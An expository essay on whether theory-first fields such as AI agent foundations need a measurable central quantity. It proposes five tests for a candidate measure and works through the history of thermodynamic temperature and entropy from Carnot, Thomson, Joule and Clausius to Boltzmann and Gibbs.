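# A Measurable Central Quantity as a Mark of Successful Theory-First Science

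## What counts as a measurable central quantity

In theory-first science, researchers work out the main concepts and results before they can build, or fully test, the systems those results describe. Thermodynamics and information theory are the usual examples. In 1824 Sadi Carnot analyzed an ideal heat engine that nobody could build, and in 1948 Claude Shannon proved limits on communication that engineers took decades to approach. Each theory came to depend on very few numbers: temperature and entropy in thermodynamics, and channel capacity in information theory. A central quantity is a number like these, which a theory defines and uses in its main laws or theorems. People could also compute these numbers for actual engines and telegraph lines and check the results, which may have contributed to the theories' success.

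Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, would like a central quantity they can measure. The essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that "information" was a vague notion until Shannon gave it a single unit that applied across many settings. It asks whether the same could be done for "optimisation", which loosely means steering the world towards outcomes that some ranking places high. The essay considers several proposals, finds a defect in each, and leaves the search open.

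The hope comes mostly from agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents in order to make advanced AI safe. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the work as an attempt to understand something real by almost exclusively mathematical means. Altair planned no experiments, arguing that the powerful agents in question did not exist yet and that existing models did not show the phenomenon. Altair compares the work to Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation, which came before general-purpose computers. A field that works this way has few ways to find its mistakes by observation, and a number that researchers could compute for a real system would give it one.

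### Scale types

Some arithmetic on the numbers a theory produces may be meaningless. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information about the things measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains the scheme with standard examples.

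The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10 using a scratch test, in which the harder mineral scratches the softer. It is an ordinal scale, which means that only the order carries information. The step from 8 to 9 need not match the step from 2 to 3, and any other ten increasing numbers would work as well. Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences are also meaningful. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two steps are equal on either scale, but the ratio of the second temperature to the first drops from 2 to 1.36. Kelvin is a ratio scale. Its zero is not arbitrary, so ratios are meaningful too, and only the size of the unit is a matter of choice. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is at about 333 kelvins and one at 30 degrees Celsius is at about 303, so the first is roughly a tenth hotter.

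Statisticians have criticized Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to guide the design of statistical software. But it works well enough for the narrower purpose of asking what a number means.

A property can also move up the scheme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop tests, which came after the scratch test, allow ratio scales for hardness. So a proposed measure of agency that only ranks systems might be a respectable beginning, though it would not yet support the claim that one system is twice as agentic as another.

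### Utility and bits

Any measure of how well a system pursues a goal needs some account of which outcomes are better. The weaker kind, a preference ordering, only ranks outcomes. The stronger kind, a utility function, also represents the agent's preferences among gambles. It gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected value (the average of these numbers, weighted by probability).

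Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that the stronger kind made sense. A person who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals an order, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 0, −8 fit that order equally well. Averages of such numbers are worthless. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

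Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found the extra information in choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds adjusted until the person has no preference. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If it happened at a chance of 1/10 instead, the ordering would be the same, but Bangkok's utility would be 1/10.

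The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Amsterdam could equally be 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then have to be 4. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Utility therefore has an interval scale, like Celsius, with no natural zero or unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* states that "only ratios of differences in utility are real". If a proposed measure changes when someone adds 100 to every utility, or doubles them all, it partly reflects the arbitrary choice of scale. The lottery method also gives no way to compare units between two people, or presumably between two machines, so a score in raw units of utility cannot show which of them is the stronger optimizer. A measure that uses only the ordering avoids these problems, but it ignores how much better one outcome is than another.

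Storage capacities measured in bits can be added. A bit is the unit of a base-2 logarithm, and the base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you must double 1 to reach it. Three on/off switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings, and log₂ 8 = 3, so together they store 3 bits. If all eight settings are equally likely, each has probability 1/8 and carries −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A fourth switch doubles the number of settings and adds one bit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave this as a reason for using logarithms, because two punched cards should hold twice as much as one, although they have vastly more than twice as many possible patterns.

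Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the unit. For example, one decimal digit is about 3.32 bits. An event that was certain to happen has zero bits in any base. Bits therefore form a ratio scale, which is much of their appeal for measuring optimization. But a measurement in bits is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, and someone has to justify those probabilities.

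### The coordination problem

Even when a theorist has defined a quantity on the right kind of scale, someone still has to show that a given procedure measures it. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, illustrates the difficulty using mass. Testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way to measure mass, but knowing that the method is reliable requires a theory of how mass relates to force and motion. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. In a simpler case, two thermometers with different fluids can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, and nobody can tell which fluid expands evenly without a thermometer that is already trustworthy.

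The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the operationalist answer in 1927, that a quantity is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. Length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulses are then strictly two quantities. This avoids the circularity, but it makes every procedure automatically right about its own quantity, so it is hard to see what improving an instrument could mean. Ernst Mach had earlier treated the choice of thermometer fluid as a convention, which has a similar drawback. Realists hold that the quantity exists whether or not anyone measures it, which explains how a measurement can be wrong and why different procedures tend to give similar results.

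Model-based accounts, which Tal favours, start from a model of the whole measurement process, covering the object, instrument and surroundings. A value is acceptable when it fits the background theory and when different instruments and models agree on it. The circularity remains, but it need not be vicious. Tal draws on the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, who describes how crude ways of telling hot from cold led to better instruments, which sharpened the concept of temperature and so led to still better instruments.

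Thalos (2023), in *The Logic of Measurement*, rejects the view that every part of measurement depends on theory. Thalos distinguishes showing that a quantity can be measured on a certain scale from showing that a particular reading is accurate, and argues that the first task needs no theory of the phenomenon. The distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the argument. Both tasks were completed long ago for temperature, but the dispute about agency is still largely over the first.

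Psychology may be a closer parallel to the study of goal-directedness than physics is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement, Joel Michell complains that psychological testers assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities without seriously checking. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt go further. They think concepts like poverty have too many sides for any single number to capture without loss of meaning. Goal-directedness could turn out to be like temperature or like poverty, and wanting to measure it does not settle which.

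### Five questions for a candidate

The foregoing suggests five things to ask of any number that someone puts forward as the central quantity of a theory.

1. Does the definition fix the number without arbitrary choices, other than the unit? Kelvin temperature passes. A measure built on utilities has to give the same answer after any shift or rescaling of them, and if it also needs a list of possible outcomes or a set of probabilities, there should be a reason for using those and no others.

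2. Can anyone compute it for a real system? A formula may be perfectly definite and still call for the probability of every possible future. One reader of Altair's essay objected that humans and present AI models are both available to try a theory of agency on, and that a theory with nothing to report about either is hard to trust on anything stronger.

3. Do independent methods agree? Shannon put the redundancy of ordinary English, the share of a text that the structure of the language determines, at roughly 50 per cent, leaving aside structure over more than about eight letters. One route to the figure was to calculate the entropy of statistical imitations of English. Another was to delete letters from a passage and see whether a person could restore them, and a third used results from cryptography. All of them came out near the same value. Agreement like this is evidence that the number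 belongs to the language and is not an artefact of one procedure.

4. Is there a law or theorem about what the quantity permits or forbids? This is its operational meaning: what a quantity tells you can or cannot be done. Entropy has one, since it is the smallest average number of bits per symbol that can represent a source without loss, as TU Berlin's *Entropy and Its Operational Meaning* puts it. Shannon also derived the formula for entropy from three reasonable-looking requirements, but added that the theory did not need the derivation and that the "real justification" of the definitions would lie in their implications. A measure of optimization that satisfies a list of attractive axioms has so far done only the part that Shannon thought dispensable.

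5. Could the check have failed? The lottery method for utilities can. A person might rank Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff and yet prefer it to every lottery between the two that offers any chance of Amsterdam, and then no utility function of the required kind exists. Compare the claim that a system "has a utility function", with the function left open. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noted that everything has one in that sense, including a table, whose goal is to sit there being a table.

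The fifth is harder to apply than it looks, because theorists are sometimes right to trust the theory over the measurement. Thomas Kuhn's example was John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. The law at first conflicted with some of the best measurements available, and chemists improved their technique by assuming it was true. But trusting the theory can also protect a bad one for a long time. It helps if the theorist can name in advance a result that would count against the measure.

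It is only a hypothesis that successful theories have a quantity that passes these tests and failed ones do not. Lord Kelvin held in 1889 that knowledge one cannot express in numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind", but the hypothesis rests on a few theories that people remember because they worked. Even within agent foundations, not everyone is looking for a number. *How theory can help AI safety*, a page from Altair's research group Dovetail, treats direct numerical calculation as the gold standard of application but doubts that the field will help at that level. Dovetail expects results more like those of complexity theory, where a programmer avoids an algorithm whose running time grows as the cube of the input size without calculating the time in seconds. If this is right, a theory of agents could succeed and still do badly on the second question. A fair test of the hypothesis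 therefore has to include theories that had a well-defined number and failed, as well as theories that succeeded without one.

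## Thermodynamic temperature, from Carnot's engine to a working scale

People measured temperature for more than two centuries before anyone could say what the numbers meant. In the 1590s Galileo revived an ancient device called the thermoscope, in which warmth expands the air trapped in a glass bulb and pushes water down a tube. The thermoscope showed changes in temperature but had no scale. According to *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024), the physician Santorio added one by marking the water level when he put snow on the bulb and again when he heated the bulb with a candle. In 1654 Ferdinando II, Grand Duke of Tuscany, sealed alcohol in a glass tube so that changes in air pressure no longer moved the liquid.

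Thermometer makers did not agree on a scale. Some calibrated their instruments with melting butter, or with the temperature of a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory. One English scale of about 1720 ran backwards, from 5 for "very hot" to 65 for freezing. A thermometer of 1754, now in Utrecht, has eighteen scales so that its owner could convert between them. Even the boiling point of water was hard to fix. *The Problem of Coordination* describes how Jean-André De Luc removed the air from water to find its true boiling point, but the water then heated well past the usual boiling point before it boiled. In 1776 the Royal Society set up a committee to find a procedure that gave the same result every time.

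Even with the fixed points settled, thermometers using different fluids could disagree widely. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26, according to figures from Hasok Chang in the lecture notes for NYU's *Inventing Temperature*. De Luc mixed hot and cold water and calculated the mixture's expected temperature. *The Problem of Coordination* (2025) reports that mercury gave the expected reading and alcohol did not. But the calculation assumes that every degree takes the same amount of heat, which later measurements disproved.

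In the 1840s Henri Regnault, working in Paris for the French government, compared gas thermometers. Their readings were almost the same for air at different densities and for most other gases. This was the best thermometry available, but it had no theory behind it. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked with Regnault in 1845, and in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848) he called the air-thermometer scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

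### Carnot's theorem

Steam engines also came before the theory. They had pumped water out of mines since the early eighteenth century, but Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824) that people were still trying to improve them "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether the work obtainable from heat has a limit, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam.

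Carnot followed the accepted theory that heat is a fluid, caloric, that cannot be created or destroyed. On this view, caloric drives an engine by falling from a hot body to a colder one, as water drives a mill, and none of it is used up. If heat passes directly from hot to cold without moving a piston, the fall is wasted. The best possible engine therefore never puts two bodies of noticeably different temperature in contact.

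Carnot imagined such an engine, with air in a cylinder, a piston, a hot body and a cold body. Its cycle has four steps:

1. The hot body touches the cylinder. The air expands slowly, drawing in heat and staying at the hot body's temperature.
2. Someone takes the hot body away. The air goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The cold body touches the cylinder. The piston compresses the air, which gives up heat and stays at the cold body's temperature.
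4. Someone takes the cold body away. Further compression warms the air until it is back where it started.

At any given volume, the air is hotter and pushes harder while it expands than while the piston compresses it, so the cycle produces net work. The cycle is also reversible. When run backwards, it takes in the same net work and carries the same heat from the cold body to the hot one.

Suppose an engine could get more work than Carnot's out of the same fall of caloric. Part of its work could drive Carnot's engine backwards and return all the caloric to the hot body. The rest would be gained with no net fall of caloric, and the pair could repeat this forever. Carnot called that "inadmissible", which leads to Carnot's theorem that no engine can do better than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures, and that all reversible engines between those temperatures do equally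 well, whatever substance they use. If one reversible engine did better than another, it could drive the other backwards and again produce work without end.

Carnot's theorem is true, but his proof is unsound, because an engine turns part of the heat it takes in into work. Rudolf Clausius and then Thomson repaired the proof around 1850. Suppose a reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from the hot body, turns 27 into work and passes 73 to the cold body, while a rival gets the same 27 units of work from only 90. If the rival drives the reversible engine backwards, the hot body loses 90 units and gains 100, while the cold body gains 63 and loses 73. No work is left over, so the pair creates no energy, but 10 units of heat have moved from cold to hot with no other change, which never happens. Thomson wrote in 1851 that Clausius and the engineer W. J. M. Rankine had reasoned much as Carnot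 did, but from a contrary axiom.

Carnot had doubts of his own, and wrote in a footnote that the principles of the theory of heat needed "the most careful examination". He also could not give a formula for the limit. He did not know, for example, whether a fall from 100 degrees to 50 yields more work than a fall from 50 to 0.

Few people read Carnot's book. In *Degrees Kelvin*, Lindley (2004) describes how the young Thomson came across an 1834 paper by Émile Clapeyron that put Carnot's argument into mathematics, then asked for the book at the bookstalls along the Seine without finding it.

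### Thomson's two scales

If the work that an ideal engine gets from heat depends only on two temperatures, then work can be used to define temperature. In 1848 Thomson proposed a scale on which a unit of heat descending through one degree yields the same work anywhere on the scale. He called the scale absolute because its definition does not depend on any particular substance.

Thomson needed Regnault's measurements of the pressure and latent heat of steam to calculate values for it. Regnault had not yet measured the density of steam, so Thomson estimated it from the gas laws. He calculated that one unit of heat, enough to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, would produce 135.7 kilogram-metres of work in falling from 100 °C to 0 °C. He also found that a unit of heat produces less work in falling through one degree of the air thermometer at high temperatures than at low ones, so the new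 scale differed noticeably from the air thermometer's. With modern values, an object at 50 °C would be at about 54 on the 1848 scale. The new scale also had no lower limit, since the point that an air thermometer would mark as −273° lay infinitely far down.

Thomson had met James Joule at a scientific meeting in Oxford in 1847. Joule had stirred water with a paddle wheel and found that a little over 780 foot-pounds of work heats a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. This meant that work could create heat, but Thomson then believed, as Carnot had, that an engine does not change the amount of heat passing through it. In a footnote to the 1848 paper, he called Joule's discoveries "very remarkable" but objected that no experiment had shown heat turning into work. By 1851 he had accepted both Joule's result and Carnot's theorem.

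Joule's result undermined the 1848 definition. If an engine consumes heat, less heat reaches the cold body than left the hot one, so no fixed "unit of heat" descends through all the degrees. The figure of 135.7 was nearly a fifth too high for the same reason, since one unit of heat drawn from a body at 100 °C can yield at most about 114 kilogram-metres when the cold body is at 0 °C.

But the loss of heat also offered a simpler definition. On the caloric theory, the heat taken in and the heat given out are equal, so their ratio is always 1 and measures nothing. If engines consume heat, the ratio varies, and by Carnot's theorem it depends only on the two temperatures. Joule and Thomson, in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1854), defined the temperatures of the two bodies as proportional to the heat that a reversible engine exchanges with each:

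T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

This works because the heat ratios multiply. If a second reversible engine takes in the heat that a first one gives out, then Q₁/Q₃ = (Q₁/Q₂) × (Q₂/Q₃). We can therefore assign a number to each temperature so that every heat ratio is the ratio of two such numbers. Thomson took those numbers as the temperatures. Their logarithms would have given essentially the 1848 scale, which is just as independent of any substance, and Carnot's theorem allows either choice. He chose the numbers themselves partly for convenience, because experiments on air had shown that the new scale would agree very closely with the air thermometer if one counted from about −273 °C. The definition can also be written Q₁/T₁ = Q₂/T₂. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) traces how Clausius later used Carnot's principle to define entropy.

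The limit that Carnot could not write down now takes two lines. The work is the difference between the heat taken in at the hot temperature and the heat given out at the cold one, W = Qₕ − Q꜀. Dividing by the heat taken in gives the efficiency of a reversible engine:

W/Qₕ = 1 − Q꜀/Qₕ = 1 − T꜀/Tₕ

For an engine between boiling water at 373 K and melting ice at 273 K, the maximum efficiency is 1 − 273/373 = 0.268, or about 27 per cent. Of every 1,000 joules it takes in, at least 732 go to the cold side, however well it is built. Heating the hot side to 473 K raises the limit to 42 per cent. This gives temperature an operational meaning of the kind described earlier, but the formula works only if temperature is measured from absolute zero. Celsius temperatures would wrongly give the first engine a maximum efficiency of 1 − 0/100, or 100 per cent.

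### The freezing point of water under pressure

An early numerical test of the theory came from ice. Thomson had noticed that, by Carnot's reasoning, water at 0 °C could be frozen without any net work. His elder brother James, an engineer, saw that this would produce work from nothing, because water expands as it freezes and can push a piston. He therefore concluded in *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point* (1849) that water under pressure must freeze at a lower temperature.

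He calculated how much pressure lowers the freezing point by imagining an engine that ran on ice. Ice in a cylinder melts at 0 °C and shrinks, taking heat from a large lake. The piston then raises the pressure, and the mixture of ice and water cools to its lower freezing point. The water is put in contact with a second lake at this temperature, where it freezes again and expands against the higher pressure. The work done in a cycle is the expansion multiplied by the extra pressure. A cubic foot of water expands by 0.087 cubic feet on freezing, so the work is 0.087 × *p* foot-pounds, where *p* is the extra pressure in pounds per square foot.

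Carnot's theorem gives the same work by another route. Melting the ice takes 4,925 units of heat. From Regnault's data on steam, William had calculated that near 0 °C each unit yields 4.97 foot-pounds for every degree it falls. If *t* is the lowering of the freezing point in degrees Celsius, then

4,925 × 4.97 × *t* = 0.087 × *p*

One atmosphere is about 2,120 pounds per square foot, so each extra atmosphere should lower the freezing point by 0.0075 °C, or 0.0135 °F. James did not try to measure this effect, which he thought was small enough to explain why nobody had noticed it.

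William Thomson built an ether thermometer, far more sensitive than a mercury one, and sealed it in an outer glass tube so that the pressure could not squeeze the bulb. He put it in a strong glass cylinder packed with ice and water and forced down a piston. He reported his first success in a letter to Michael Faraday the same day. *The effect of pressure in lowering the freezing-point of water experimentally demonstrated* gives two further comparisons.

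| Report | Added pressure (atmospheres) | Predicted lowering (°F) | Observed lowering (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, 10 January 1850 | about 19 | 0.256 | 0.25 |
| Paper, February 1850 | 8.1 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Paper, February 1850 | 16.8 | 0.227 | 0.232 |

Thomson was surprised that the figures agreed so well and, probably rightly, put it down partly to chance, since his pressure gauge and thermometer calibration were both crude. The letter also mentions a reading at about 9 atmospheres, which works out to roughly 0.107 °F against a prediction of 0.12 °F.

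This was a good test, even allowing for some luck in how closely the decimals agreed. The freezing point might have stayed the same or risen. The key figure of 4.97 came from measurements on steam, and only Carnot's theorem gave any reason to apply it to ice. But the test could not have shown that the caloric theory, which James still assumed in his calculation, was false. At 16.8 atmospheres the two lakes differ by about 0.13 °C, and the engine would turn only about one part in two thousand of the heat into work, so a theory in which no heat disappears gives practically the same prediction.

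Thirty years later, in *On the Lowering of the Freezing-Point of Water by Pressure* (1880), James Dewar chose the freezing point of water as a severe test of the accuracy of the pressure gauge on a new pump.

### Measuring without the ideal engine

The 1854 definition refers to a perfectly reversible engine, which nobody can build. Joule and Thomson needed a process they could carry out, with a result that depended on absolute temperature in a way the theory could specify. They noted that data on the pressure and volume of a gas, however extensive, only relate the gas to whatever thermometer the experimenter uses, so the experiment had to involve heat.

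They pumped air through a coiled copper pipe in a water bath to bring it to a steady temperature, then forced it through a plug of cotton wool or silk, which lowered its pressure. They compared the temperature of the air leaving the plug with that of the bath. Because the temperature could drift for up to half an hour after a change of pressure, they ran the pump for at least an hour and a half before recording anything. Air at about 36 pounds per square inch cooled by 0.35 °C as it expanded to atmospheric pressure, and air at about 79 pounds cooled by 1.11 °C, which is roughly a quarter of a degree for each atmosphere of pressure drop.

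The cooling matters because an ideal gas, one whose volume at constant pressure is exactly proportional to absolute temperature, would not cool at all. The amount by which a real gas cools therefore shows how far it departs from the ideal. In modern notation,

T = (V + C·j) / (dV/dT)

Here V is the volume of a quantity of gas, dV/dT is its expansion per degree at constant pressure, C is its heat capacity and *j* is the cooling per unit drop in pressure. Without C·j, the correction supplied by the experiment, the formula gives the temperature one would infer from the expansion of the gas alone.

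The expansion of air alone would put melting ice at 272.85 degrees above absolute zero. Joule and Thomson calculated a correction of 0.83, which raised the figure to 273.68, and a different treatment of the data gave 273.72. They settled on about 273.7, with an uncertainty of two or three tenths of a degree. The modern figure is 273.15, so their error was larger than they had allowed for, and the uncorrected figure was closer. Their comparison of the air thermometer with the absolute scale held up better in practice. They found that the standard air thermometer differed from the absolute scale by less than a twentieth of a degree between 0 and 100 °C, and by only 0.4 degrees at 300 °C.

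This appears circular, because Joule and Thomson were correcting thermometers using cooling they had measured with thermometers. They also relied on Regnault's expansion data, which he had recorded in degrees of the air thermometer. The coordination problem arises again here, even though the theory already defined temperature precisely.

The circularity causes little error because the correction is small. If the degrees on Joule and Thomson's thermometers were wrong by 1 per cent, a correction of 0.83 of a degree would be wrong by less than 0.01 of a degree. An imperfect scale is therefore good enough to calculate a much better one, and one can recalculate the correction with the better scale if more accuracy is needed.

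Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before to better serve some aim of inquiry. The NYU notes compare it to Newton's method for solving an equation. One guesses a solution, uses the slope of the curve at that point to find a better guess, and repeats. No guess needs to be right, but the method can fail if the first is too far off. Chang also gives the example of mixing two fluids in a vessel whose initial temperature affects the result. Ideally the vessel would start at the temperature of the mixture, but that is what the experimenter is trying to find. So the experimenter starts the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measures the mixture, and repeats the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature.

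Chang distinguishes enrichment, in which a later stage refines an earlier one, from self-correction, in which the later stage overturns part of the earlier one. An example of self-correction is people coming to trust thermometers over their own skin. Similarly, Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier assumed that gas thermometers were approximately right and used them to calculate the instruments' errors.

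Chang judges this by gains in qualities such as accuracy and consistency and scope, rather than by closeness to the truth, which nobody can check. A realist may find this too modest, since the theory gives a reason for the corrected scales to agree. Each gas has its own cooling effect, which should account for its departure from the ideal. If different gases had still disagreed after correction, repeating the procedure would not have helped, and the fault would have been in the theory or the experiments.

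### The kelvin

Joule and Thomson kept the hundred degrees between freezing and boiling so that existing thermometers would remain usable. They thought it better in principle to assign a number to a single fixed temperature, and wrote that this method "must be adopted ultimately". An international conference adopted it a century later, in 1954, by setting the triple point of water, the one temperature at which ice, water and vapour can exist together, at exactly 273.16 K.

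The unit still depended on a substance, and laboratories had to worry about the purity of their water. Since May 2019 the kelvin has been defined by fixing the Boltzmann constant *k*, which relates temperature to energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In a gas of single atoms, such as argon, the average kinetic energy of an atom at temperature *T* is (3/2)*k**T*. The triple point of water must now be measured, and could in principle differ slightly from 273.16 K.

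One way to use the definition is to measure the speed of sound in argon. At low pressure the square of the speed is 5*kT*/3*m*, where *m* is the mass of an atom, so the speed gives the temperature directly. At the triple point of water the speed is about 308 metres per second. The method is extremely accurate, but Machin notes that measuring a single temperature can take a week. Most laboratories therefore still calibrate ordinary thermometers, such as platinum resistance thermometers, against an internationally agreed table of fixed points, a system that began in 1927.

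### How far the theory came first

Thermodynamics is a weaker example of theory-first science than its reputation suggests. Thomson redefined temperature, which people had been measuring for generations, so he did not have to persuade anyone that it was a quantity. Between freezing and boiling, his final definition changed the readings of the best thermometers by less than a twentieth of a degree. His calculations depended on Regnault's tables, which the French government had ordered to get data on steam engines. He needed Joule's experiments to convince him that the caloric theory was wrong, although Carnot had already suspected it.

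Theory came first for the limit on engine efficiency and for the absolute definition of temperature, but not for temperature as a quantity or for most of the data. Engineers had built engines for more than a century without discovering that their efficiency had a limit, let alone one that was the same for every working substance. Lindley thinks that Carnot's imaginary cycle seemed irrelevant to engineers who were busy with leaks and friction. Theory also predicted that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, which no experimenter had noticed.

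Joule and Thomson could use ordinary thermometers to correct ordinary thermometers because the instruments were already nearly right. Researchers who take temperature as a model for a measure of agency have no such instruments, so they cannot start by making small corrections.

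## Entropy, from a ratio of heat to temperature to a count of states

Entropy owes more to theory than temperature does. People had felt heat and cold long before Thomson defined an absolute temperature scale, but nobody has felt entropy, and no instrument reads it directly. It first appeared as a sum in an argument about heat engines.

In the ideal engine of the previous section, heat divided by absolute temperature is the same on the hot side as on the cold side, 2.68 joules per kelvin for every 1,000 joules taken in at 373 K. If heat given out counts as negative, the two ratios add up to zero. Clausius showed that the sum is zero for every reversible cycle, however many temperatures it passes through.

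### Clausius's sum

In *The Mechanical Theory of Heat*, a collection that includes his 1854 memoir, Clausius started from the principle that heat never passes from a colder to a warmer body without some other change. He noticed that an engine both turns some heat into work and moves some from hot to cold. In a reversible cycle these two changes compensate for each other, so he looked for a way to assign them values that cancel.

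1. Turning work into an amount of heat Q at temperature *t* has the value Q × *f*(*t*), where *f* is an unknown function that is the same for all substances. Turning heat into work has the same value with a minus sign.
2. Moving heat Q from temperature *t*₁ to *t*₂ has the value Q × F(*t*₁, *t*₂), where F is also unknown.
3. By combining two cycles so that some of their heat flows cancelled, Clausius showed that F(*t*₁, *t*₂) = *f*(*t*₂) − *f*(*t*₁). Moving heat therefore has the same value as turning it into work at the first temperature and back into heat at the second.
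4. Only *f* was left to find. Clausius wrote it as 1/T and used the behaviour of gases to show that T is the temperature counted from about −273 °C.

The total value for a cycle is then the sum of Q/T over every exchange of heat. Suppose this sum were not zero for some reversible cycle. Simple engines could cancel most of the changes and convert what remained into a flow of heat from cold to hot, with nothing to make up for it. If the remainder had the wrong sign for this, one could run the whole cycle backwards. Either way the principle would be broken, so the sum must be zero. When the temperature varies continuously, the sum becomes an integral around the cycle:

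∮ dQ/T = 0

Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, reports being unable to follow Clausius's argument in translation, and points out that Clausius could have taken a shorter route from the heat ratio for a single engine. Thomson had written down a sum of Q/T equal to zero earlier in 1854, but he did not turn it into an integral and so missed what follows from it.

If a body goes reversibly from state A to state B by one route and returns by another, Q/T sums to zero over the round trip, so the total from A to B must be the same by either route. For example, one mole of an ideal gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) at 300 K can double its volume by expanding slowly at that temperature, taking in 1,729 joules of heat. It can reach the same final state if it is heated at constant pressure to 600 K, which doubles its volume, and then cooled at that volume back to 300 K. The net heat taken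 in is then 2,494 joules. The heat depends on the route, but the total of Q/T is 5.76 joules per kelvin on both.

Each state of the gas therefore has a number, and Q/T along any reversible route between two states is the difference between their numbers. Clausius named this number "entropy" in 1865, in *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations*. He took the name from the Greek for transformation because a classical word could be used unchanged in all modern languages.

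Entropy also gave a reason to prefer Thomson's 1854 temperature scale to his 1848 one. Carnot's theorem allowed both, but Saslow argues that entropy settles the choice, because only on the later scale does one divide heat by the temperature itself. If we labelled temperatures by their squares, we would have to divide by the square root of the label. This argument perhaps rests more on simplicity than on necessity, but it is a better reason for the choice than agreement with the air thermometer.

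### Melting a kilogram of ice

In practice, people calculate entropy from measurements of heat and temperature. Melting is the easiest case because the temperature stays constant. A kilogram of ice takes in about 333,400 joules as it melts at 273.15 K, so its entropy rises by 333,400/273.15, or about 1,220 joules per kelvin.

Calculating the entropy gained as the water then warms takes more care, because the temperature keeps changing. One measures the heat capacity, which is the heat needed per degree, splits the warming into small steps, divides the heat for each step by the temperature at that step, and adds the results. Between 0 and 25 °C, the entropy increases by about 367 joules per kelvin.

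If the ice melts in a room at 20 °C, the room loses the same 333,400 joules, but at 293.15 K, so its entropy falls by only 1,137 joules per kelvin. The total entropy of the ice and the room therefore rises by 83 joules per kelvin. For the water to freeze again by giving its heat back to the warm room, the total would have to fall by the same amount, which never happens. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a set of bodies isolated from everything else never decreases. It stays the same in a reversible process and rises in any other.

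A freezer can make ice in a warm room because it also turns work into heat. The second law sets the minimum work required. For each kilogram of ice, the room's entropy has to rise by at least 1,220 joules per kelvin, which at 293.15 K takes about 357,800 joules of heat. Only 333,400 joules come from the water, so the freezer must supply at least 24,400 joules of work, whatever its design.

Entropy can rise even when no heat flows. If the mole of gas at 300 K expands into an empty vessel of the same size, it takes in no heat and does no work. But it ends in the same state as after the slow expansion, so its entropy still rises by 5.76 joules per kelvin. One has to calculate the change along a reversible route, even if the gas did not follow one.

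Clausius went much further and declared that "the entropy of the universe strives toward a maximum". He conceded in the same paper that he had not yet worked out how to include radiant heat.

### Counting states

None of this requires atoms. Ludwig Boltzmann and others later explained entropy by distinguishing two ways to describe a gas. The macrostate is what an experimenter records, such as the volume and temperature. A microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. A vast number W of microstates fit a single macrostate, and

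S = *k* ln W

where *k* is the Boltzmann constant and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes the entropies of separate bodies add, as it does with bits.

For the expanding gas, the formula gives the same entropy increase that we calculated from the heat. Doubling the volume gives each molecule twice as many places to be, so N molecules have 2ᴺ times as many microstates. The entropy rises by *k* ln 2ᴺ = N*k* ln 2, which for one mole is 5.76 joules per kelvin.

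Josiah Willard Gibbs's formula also covers microstates that are not equally likely. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of microstate *i*, then

S = −*k* Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

With two equally likely states, this is *k* ln 2, or 0.69*k*, the same as Boltzmann's formula gives. If one state has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, it drops to 0.33*k*. We need this version for a body in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, because its high-energy states are less likely than its low-energy ones. McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, notes that the two definitions give the same observable results for large systems.

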